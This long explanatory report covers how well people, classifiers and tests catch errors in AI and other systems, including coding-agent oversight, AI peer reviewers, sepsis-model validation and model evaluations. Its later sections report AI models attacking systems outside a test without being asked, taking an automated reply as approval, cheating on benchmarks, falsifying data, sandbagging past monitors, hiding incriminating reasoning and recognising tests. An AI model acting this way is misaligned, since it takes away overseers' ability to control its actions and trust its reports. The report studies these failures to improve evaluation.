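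The classifier's two stages show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The first stage is quick and errs towards blocking. It missed only 6.6 per cent of the unauthorised actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The second stage rechecks more slowly whatever the first one blocked. This cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. An attentive user can judge this better, because she knows what she agreed to. The post describes the classifier as a substantial improvement for people who had switched permission prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. It advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The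 August article still gives similar advice for high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems customers use).

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The comparison avoids an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

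A classifier could help human reviewers by filtering the actions they see. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier performs as it did in the engineering post. Of a million actions, it would block about 830 dangerous ones and 4,000 harmless ones. About one in six blocked actions would be dangerous, so a person who reviewed only those would have much more reason to look closely, but she would never see the other 170 dangerous actions. Claude Code partly works this way, returning to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

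### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The planted command makes that interpretation plausible, but the approval rate would not establish it alone. The share of items that a reviewer rejects depends on three quantities:

share rejected = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

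An approval log gives only the left-hand side. The table shows four invented reviewers who each approve 970 of 1,000 commands.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands present | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every danger and nothing else | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects commands at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Rejects only commands that look slow | 5 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
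| Finds every danger but is overcautious | 2 | 2 | 28 | 100% |

A low approval rate is just as ambiguous. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. They may be reading plans more carefully, because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and describes decisions they care about. But a user can also reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has thought of a new requirement, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

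The log also leaves out every action the agent took without asking permission. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. A company that counted approvals in these sessions would measure only the actions that users had left open to review.

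### Physicians and AI-drafted messages

An approval test in medicine also had a low catch rate, though higher than Anthropic's. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied primary care physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patient messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each saw 18 messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked the physicians' edits to see whether they had removed each error before "sending" the reply.

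Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to epocrates, a clinical reference service. If that range comes from counting each of the four erroneous drafts separately, physicians caught 25 to 35 per cent of the errors. The task was closer to their ordinary work than the mammogram experiments with simulated AI advice, because physicians who answer patients' messages already edit and send text. But no patient received the replies, only 20 physicians took part, and more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which probably made the errors easier to notice.

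Other medical evidence is more favourable to human review. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. If these are shares of notes, human review removed such errors from about seven in eight affected notes. Speech-recognition errors often produce a word that makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's mistakes usually read well. A clinician may also correct her own dictation from memory.

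*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that physicians in live trials of AI-drafted replies used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they did use. This is evidence that physicians pay attention to the drafts, but not that they catch a high share of the errors. The drafts were generally longer than physicians' own replies, so a physician might shorten a draft or soften its tone and still leave a wrong dose in place.

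### Programmers overseeing a coding agent

A programmer who receives finished code has more to examine than a user who sees a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people in a laboratory as they each oversaw a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

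Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. The rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Beginners succeeded in 17 per cent of their tasks, intermediate programmers in 39 per cent and advanced programmers in 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Programming skill seems to have helped more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference.

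Participants' confidence gave little warning of missed defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught and only one rated herself less thorough. Organisations that want reviewers to report on their own work may therefore learn more by asking what they checked than how sure they are.

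Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer checking probably helped, as the search model predicts, but the first figure also includes time spent repairing the code. Participants also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they caught the defect (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent). Many were probably reading or thinking, which software that measures oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes would not have recorded.

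The silent-defect rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Practice and this feedback may both have contributed. Seeing a visible failure seems to have helped only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and different tasks appeared in different positions, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

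Before this experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said of a system with a good record, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they had deliberately stopped checking work that mattered little, which may be a reasonable use of their time. Several realized they had been careless only when something went visibly wrong, so a defect with no visible effect would not have alerted them.

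### AI reviewers and missing information

Organisations increasingly use AI systems to review documents, either alone or before a person sees them. Planting errors in documents can test these systems cheaply. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

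Running the same model three times did not find more errors, but adding different models did, as theory predicts for a second reviewer. Litvak did not count false alarms, however. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, so without checking each comment, nobody can say how much time an editor would waste on the rest.

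In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) placed 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They also measured false alarms by giving each AI reviewer a clean copy of every paper. The best of the twelve systems caught 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent on the clean copies.

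Catch rates depended heavily on the kind of error and on the reviewer's tools. One system that could run its own calculations caught 91 per cent of the numerical errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 47 per cent of the citations in that field that misrepresented another paper, and no other system caught more than 27 per cent. The researchers built Skepthical themselves. They fixed its settings before they chose the papers, but independent tests would still be useful. Two smaller models that other developers had trained specifically for reviewing caught less than 3 per cent of all errors.

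Omissions are even harder to catch. The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader might ask whether they had left out an inconvenient result, but no system flagged the deletion.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined this weakness in medical notes. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and a second AI model, called a judge, often compares the note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues prepared pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, which was a missing fact from the consultation in 293 pairs and added or altered content in 202.

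They tested eight basic judge designs. The designs scored the flawed note below its intact copy 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and random guessing would score 50 per cent. In practice a judge sees only one note, which makes the task harder. The table shows how often different designs flagged a note that lacked a fact, and how often they flagged a complete one.

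| Judge design | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on accuracy and completeness, eight answers combined | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score out of ten, eight answers combined | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps that list the facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that asks the judge to list and check the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first design has the highest catch rate, but it also flags almost a third of the complete notes, so most of its apparent success comes from flagging notes too readily. The last two do better because they replace the vague question of whether anything is missing with specific ones, such as whether the note records the patient's penicillin allergy, but they still miss most omissions. At least one author works at Composo, which uses a judge of this kind in its business. The company's judge was among the systems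 that did poorly on omissions, so the main finding does not favor the company.

This weakness matters because omissions are common. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors in AI-drafted notes. An organisation that tested its judge only on wrong or invented statements could measure a high catch rate and still miss most of the errors its scribe makes.

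It is less clear whether people share the weakness. The physicians Biro and colleagues tested caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. *For the record* suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to catch, since they have to recognise what is absent. Unlike a physician who was in the room, a reviewer who has only the note cannot compare it with a memory of the consultation. A reviewer who checks twenty figures in one of the company briefs against the filings will not notice that the system left out a large lawsuit, unless her checklist covers lawsuits or she reads the filing herself.

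### Less time for each item

A reviewer who could find an error may not have time to look for it. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied this in US patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when promoted. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) summarises the evidence that after such promotions, examiners search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. More experience should have made the examiners better, so the decline is hard to explain without the loss of time, but a promotion can also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work.

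In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had signed refusals of more than 300,000 payment requests picked out by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

A very short review time is enough, without planted errors, to rule out a careful review of the individual case. A doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, for example. A long review time proves less, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

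AI can reduce the time available to review each item simply by producing more items. Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the total reviewing time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers have to skip some items or check all of them less thoroughly. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays the shortage by only 2.6 years. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast of any particular office's workload.

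The organisation's own records may conceal the shortage. Suppose the investment firm's reviewer spends 33 hours a month on fifty briefs and catches 24 of their 30 errors. The firm then doubles the number of briefs without giving her more time. If her catch rate follows the search model, it falls from 80 to about 55 per cent. She now catches 33 of 60 errors, so the log contains more corrections than before, even though she misses 27 errors instead of 6.

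### How much agent activity people read

AI companies face an extreme version of this problem, because their own agents produce far more work than their staff can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

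The estimate combines the companies' published figures. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts, each the record of one agent's session. That is roughly one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of that total, or at most one in a million. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of the records of coding agents' work went to a person for review.

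These percentages measure different things. Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform, while OpenAI's count the cases that its monitors passed on. Neither includes the reading that engineers ordinarily do when they use an agent's code. Having people review only a small share can be sensible if the monitors reliably select the right cases. At Anthropic, people read only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. The chance that a person sees a particular problem therefore depends almost entirely on those systems.

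Pistillo and colleagues propose using planted flaws to measure how well monitors and human reviewers together catch problems. A company would insert known problems, such as a code change with a hidden security weakness, throughout its agents' activity and report the share that neither the monitors nor the reviewers found. The researchers suggest a similar test for major decisions, in which agents would submit deliberately flawed proposals and the company would count how many the responsible people rejected.

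Other fields already test reviewers with planted cases. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens. Clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't, alongside samples from real patients. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work at the companies that build them. Apollo Research has tested the automated part of the review. In a two-week pilot for Anthropic, it gave the auto mode classifier synthetic attacks, and the catch rate rose from 88 to 93 per cent after Anthropic made changes. Apollo therefore has a professional interest in more testing, though that is no reason to doubt the gap it describes.

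They also propose measuring how long people take to act. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. This would count as a success in a catch rate. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, clearing them at 50 reviews a week would take almost two years, although a company could presumably work faster in an emergency.

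### Why planted errors can overstate detection

Reviewers often behave differently when they suspect a test. Airport staff know that some of the weapons they see are fictitious, and the physicians and programmers knew they were taking part in a study. Pistillo and colleagues therefore expect tests with planted flaws to overstate how well both people and AI models detect flaws in real use. A firm can reduce the problem by planting errors in ordinary work without announcing when. It then needs a reliable way to remove the errors that reviewers miss, so that a client never receives a figure the firm falsified.

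The frequency of planted errors may also affect the catch rate. A tester needs dozens of errors to measure that rate with any precision, and if they arrive within a few weeks, the reviewer sees far more errors than usual. The low-prevalence effect suggests that she will then catch a larger share of them. Anthropic avoided this by planting only one command in each session, but it needed more than a thousand testers.

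Planted errors may also differ from the errors reviewers need to catch. Someone has to think of each error before planting it, and tends to choose a definite one confined to one place. The first errors in Litvak's test were so obvious that the models found almost all of them, and a firm that stopped at that version would have reported an excellent catch rate. Litvak had to make the errors subtler several times before the test could separate good reviewers from poor ones.

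Real errors in an agent's work can spread over many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the causes of 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. Half of the original errors occurred before the run was 18 per cent complete, and the visible failure usually came much later. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. These figures are approximate because an AI model did the tracing and the sample includes only failed runs. They still suggest that planting a wrong command on one screen poorly simulates an early mistake that later steps repeat and build on.

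A planted-error test can also understate detection. Apollo Research designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic cautions that the remaining 7 per cent miss rate does not apply to ordinary use. People with nothing at stake in a test may also check less than they would at work. Whether a test overstates or understates detection therefore depends on its design, and a catch rate means little unless the report also states what the errors were, how often they appeared and what the reviewers knew.

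One partial remedy is to calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error and weight it by how often that kind occurs naturally. Suppose the investment firm plants 20 wrong figures and 20 omissions, and its reviewer catches 16 of the wrong figures and 4 of the omissions. Her overall catch rate is 50 per cent. If omissions make up four-fifths of the system's real errors, her rate in ordinary use would be about 32 per cent. The firm can't get those proportions from her log of corrections, so it has to rebuild a random sample of briefs from the filings and compare them with the system's versions.

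## Behavioural tests of the model itself

Behavioural testing can show which errors a system makes, and how often, before anyone relies on the system. It sometimes reveals undocumented faults. But tests have faults too, and these may cause a model to pass or fail.

### Building a test for the company briefs

Suppose the investment firm wants to test its drafting system before analysts use it. The validator first writes down the system's intended use, which is to draft one-page briefs from English-language filings for analysts who will quote the figures to clients. The test therefore includes English-language filings with accounts in yen, but not filings in Japanese.

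She then lists the failures that would do the most damage and looks for filings that would expose each one. A random sample would contain too few of these filings. If one company in fifty restates its accounts, a hundred random filings will include about two restatements. She collects sixty filings for each serious failure, and another sixty at random to estimate the error rate in everyday use. A colleague extracts the right answers before the system runs, so its output can't influence his reading.

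The validator also sets the pass mark in advance, because once she has seen the results she may be tempted to call them good enough. She allows 3 per cent of ordinary figures to be wrong, since reviewers will check those figures. She allows no serious failures, because sixty filings without one are just enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such failures occur less than 5 per cent of the time. She counts a blank as an error if the filing contains the figure. The results below are invented.

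| Sixty filings of each kind | What counts as an error | Allowed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, chosen at random | Any wrong figure | 36 of 1,200 | 26 |
| Changed financial year | Net income from the wrong period | 0 of 60 | 9 |
| Accounts in a foreign currency | Wrong currency or unit | 0 of 60 | 0 |
| Accounts later restated | Revenue figure missing or out of date | 0 of 60 | 21 |
| Large lawsuit disclosed | No mention of the lawsuit | 0 of 60 | 33 |

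The system would have passed a test on ordinary filings alone. With the full results, the firm can limit the system to the companies it handles well or ask the developer to fix it.

A validator who asks for a repair should give the developer only half of the sixty filings and keep the rest hidden. Suppose the repaired system gets all thirty shared filings right but still fails on nine of the thirty hidden ones. The developer has probably fixed the errors for the companies in the shared filings and left the underlying problem in place. If the validator had shared all sixty, she might have seen a perfect score. She will also need new hidden filings after a few rounds, because the developer learns something about the hidden ones from every result she reports.

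An AI system can give different answers to the same input, so she should run each filing several times. Repeated runs show how consistent the system is, but only more filings show whether it works for different companies. Finding rare failures takes many runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes a test by Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have had only about a 16 per cent chance of catching this. To avoid wasting runs, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has released a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise.

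Testers should also give the system the instructions and tools it will have in use. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, caused an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised purchase 18.8 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 8.0 per cent when Sol had a policy listing the actions that need a user's approval. For Astra, the policy made little difference (3.4 per cent without it and 3.0 per cent with it). A company that tested Sol without the policy and then deployed it with the policy would have estimated the risk at more than twice its actual level.

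### A sepsis model that outsiders tested late

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early. Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Fierce Healthcare reported in 2021 that 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model.

That year Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which they described as the model's first independent validation. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Bank supervisors call this method outcomes analysis. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays.

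The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that it scores a random stay with sepsis higher than a random stay without it, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported substantially better performance. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. That amounts to more than 1,600 missed cases in under eleven months. The study can't show how many of those patients came to harm, because doctors may have recognised sepsis without an alert.

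Epic disputed the study, partly over what to count as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to identify it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but said billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Hospitals bill for the sepsis their doctors have recognised, so a model may score well against those codes by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating. A hospital that bought the model for earlier warnings needed a different test.

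A hospital could therefore have had complete and honest documents and still have expected too much of the model. It might also have been unable to examine the documents closely. Wong and colleagues complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

Their result came from a single health system. A later study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. These hospitals probably had the most to gain from a good warning system. Each hospital would need to test the model on its own past patients, even if the model had done well elsewhere.

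### An unrequested attack in a simulation

AISI tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September 2026. It placed the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI recorded whether the model attacked software outside the exercise without being asked. Other AI models simulated the responses to everything the model did, so it could not reach a real system. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity.

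Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, gives a lower figure from AISI's testing of Astra, 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs). The two figures may come from different rounds of testing or different ways of counting.

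In the runs OpenAI reported, the exercise's instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. An organisation that uses such a model can therefore reduce the risk considerably by stating what is off limits, but it can't rely on the instruction alone.

In the same test, Astra often asked for permission before it acted, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company that answers its agents' requests with a standard message could end up with a record of approvals that no person gave.

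OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour had ranked the models the other way round. OpenAI gave the models very hard security problems and planted a tempting target, known as a honeypot, outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. OpenAI developed this test after an earlier incident involving its agents and did not train Astra on honeypots built to resemble it, though training did penalise cheating in other tasks. Both tests gave the model a hard problem and a forbidden shortcut, but a validator who ran only one of them would have judged a different model safer depending on which test it was. It is worth having at least two tests for a serious failure, one of them designed by someone other than the developer.

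According to AISI, the main limitation of its result is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act outside a simulation. However, AISI had already seen agents exceed their limits in an earlier evaluation, with actions directed at real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs. AISI identified 19 cases, 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of Sol. Those cases make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a product of simulation, although none came from Astra.

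### Searching for a flaw that someone has hidden

AISI based its test on incidents that had already happened, and it describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent open problem. Auditing games measure how well investigators can find such failures. In these planted-error tests for validators, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others search for it without knowing what it is.

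In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden aim of doing whatever it predicted reward models (the automated scorers used in training) would rate highly, including exploiting their mistakes. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it inputs and read its answers.

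A company that buys a model from a vendor usually has about the same access as the fourth team. Because only one team had such limited access, the game is weak evidence of how much the missing access mattered, but it supports asking a vendor for more than a login. Every team examined a flawed model, so the game couldn't measure how often investigators would report a hidden aim in a sound one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose, for instance to conceal a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models, some sound and some sandbagging, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging ones. AISI counts ten detection methods in the game, but the investigators could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Training a sandbagging model on a correct example restored its full performance. But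 the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

OpenAI had a similar result with Astra in 2026. When its researchers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. Because Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that it can sandbag, but not much evidence about whether it would choose to. Still, a validator who relies on a low score to rule out a dangerous ability should also try training the model to show that ability.

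### Test items that are wrong

Validators usually assume that a test's answers are correct. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. It gives an AI system a description of a fault in a public software project, and hidden automatic tests check whether the system has fixed it. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an earlier one. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

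OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions because of details the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. Others checked for features the description had left out.

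That amounts to 82 faulty problems, all of which had passed the review by three experts. The second review had an advantage because it concentrated on problems that a capable model kept failing. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would have scored 83.6 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so there was little room for real improvement.

Some models had also seen the answers. Testers call this contamination, and it means that a score partly measures memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description did not mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question systems from three companies. For at least some problems, every system could reproduce the original fix or exact details of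 the problem description.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the set's 731 problems. AI agents investigated the flagged problems and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4 per cent of the set) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem, and their review found 249 (34.1 per cent) to be broken. The engineers formed their own judgement before they saw the automatic analysis. That may have helped them find more faults, but OpenAI did not compare them with engineers who saw the analysis first. Neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

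The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on this set. If every broken problem had been impossible, no model could have scored above 73 per cent. Some of the broken problems had lenient tests that an incomplete repair could pass, but counting those as solvable raises the ceiling only to about 77 per cent. The models therefore probably passed some problems by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering them or looking them up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

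The most direct remedy is to examine individual items, including ones the model passed. The first audit looked only at problems a model had struggled with, so it was unlikely to find lenient tests. Both audits took a lot of expert time, but they found many faults, which is good evidence that this kind of review works.

The remedy for contamination is to use private or recent test items. After Astra scored 100 per cent on a security benchmark, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed software flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol, so memory alone doesn't seem to explain its lead. The investment firm could test its system on filings published after the model's training data ends, as Lijo did.

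Faults in the test environment can also distort results. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A validator could not have learned this from the success rate alone, and so needs to read some records of successful runs as well as failed ones.

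### Scoring rules that change the result

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, obtained three very different 50 per cent time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. Instead of solving a task as instructed, Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for example to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software.

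| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three rules fully solves the problem. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even before that, only five of the set's 228 tasks were for work lasting 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

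METR did not treat any of the results as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Publishing all three results prevented anyone from choosing the most convenient one, but a reliable measurement would require more long tasks and tasks that are harder to cheat on. Clearer instructions might also help. METR believes that a task's wording affects how often models cheat, and the attacks AISI reported became much rarer once the instructions were more explicit. AISI also found cheating in all of its own tests of cybersecurity ability.

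The investment firm could face the same difficulty even if nobody cheats. Suppose that 12 of the 21 errors on restated accounts were blanks and 9 were out-of-date figures. The system is right 65 per cent of the time if the firm counts blanks as errors, 81 per cent if it leaves them out, and 85 per cent if it counts them as correct because a blank can't mislead a client. Each rule is reasonable, so the validator chose one before she saw the results.

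A scoring rule can reverse a ranking. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, awards points for each useful item an answer contains, so longer answers tend to score higher. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 led Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 with answers about 30 per cent longer. After an adjustment for length, Sol led by 57.0 to 56.5. The adjustment reduces the reward for padding, but someone has to choose and justify the size of the penalty.

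### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can hide a model's faults, but it can also make the model behave worse than it would in use, if the model treats the test as a toy environment where its actions don't matter. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested.

In one earlier OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Newer models have shown higher rates, though on different tests. Apollo Research found it in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs and 27.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's at the same high reasoning setting, and in 50.6 per cent of Astra's runs at its highest setting. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence either way about its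 alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

It is hard to hide every clue about where an AI system is being tested. AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the people running it.

Building tests from real work may be more effective than disguising artificial ones. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had the models Sol and Astra each produce a new ending. Another AI model simulated the responses of any tools they used. To check how realistic the results were, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 42.6 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would give 50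 per cent.

Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 per cent of these simulated tasks, far below its rate in Apollo's tests. In the original work, which came from a mixture of models, the rate was 0.76 per cent. The simulation therefore seems to reduce evaluation awareness without removing it.

An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test. This check is useful because the gap would have narrowed if Astra had behaved better only when it mentioned being tested. But it can't rule out that a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

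OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Because the monitor judged misbehaviour partly from that reasoning, some of the fall in flags could come from Astra revealing less. A low rate of stated evaluation awareness could also understate how often Astra recognises that it is being tested. Comparing only the models' actions would help, although OpenAI points out that actions alone often don't show whether a mistake was deliberate.

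Another remedy is to keep checking the model in real use, where it has no test to recognise. OpenAI does this by monitoring Astra's tool use after release. It would need to publish the monitor's catch rate on ordinary traffic to show how well this works.

In June 2026, METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught worse behaviour too. It added that it could be more concerned about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. Astra, released ten weeks later, showed fewer faults in most of OpenAI's tests and more often recognised that it was being tested. These results fit METR's concern, but OpenAI would also expect them if its training had improved the model. METR believes that a traditional pre-release test can't settle the question, because settling it requires deep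 access to the developer's internal systems.

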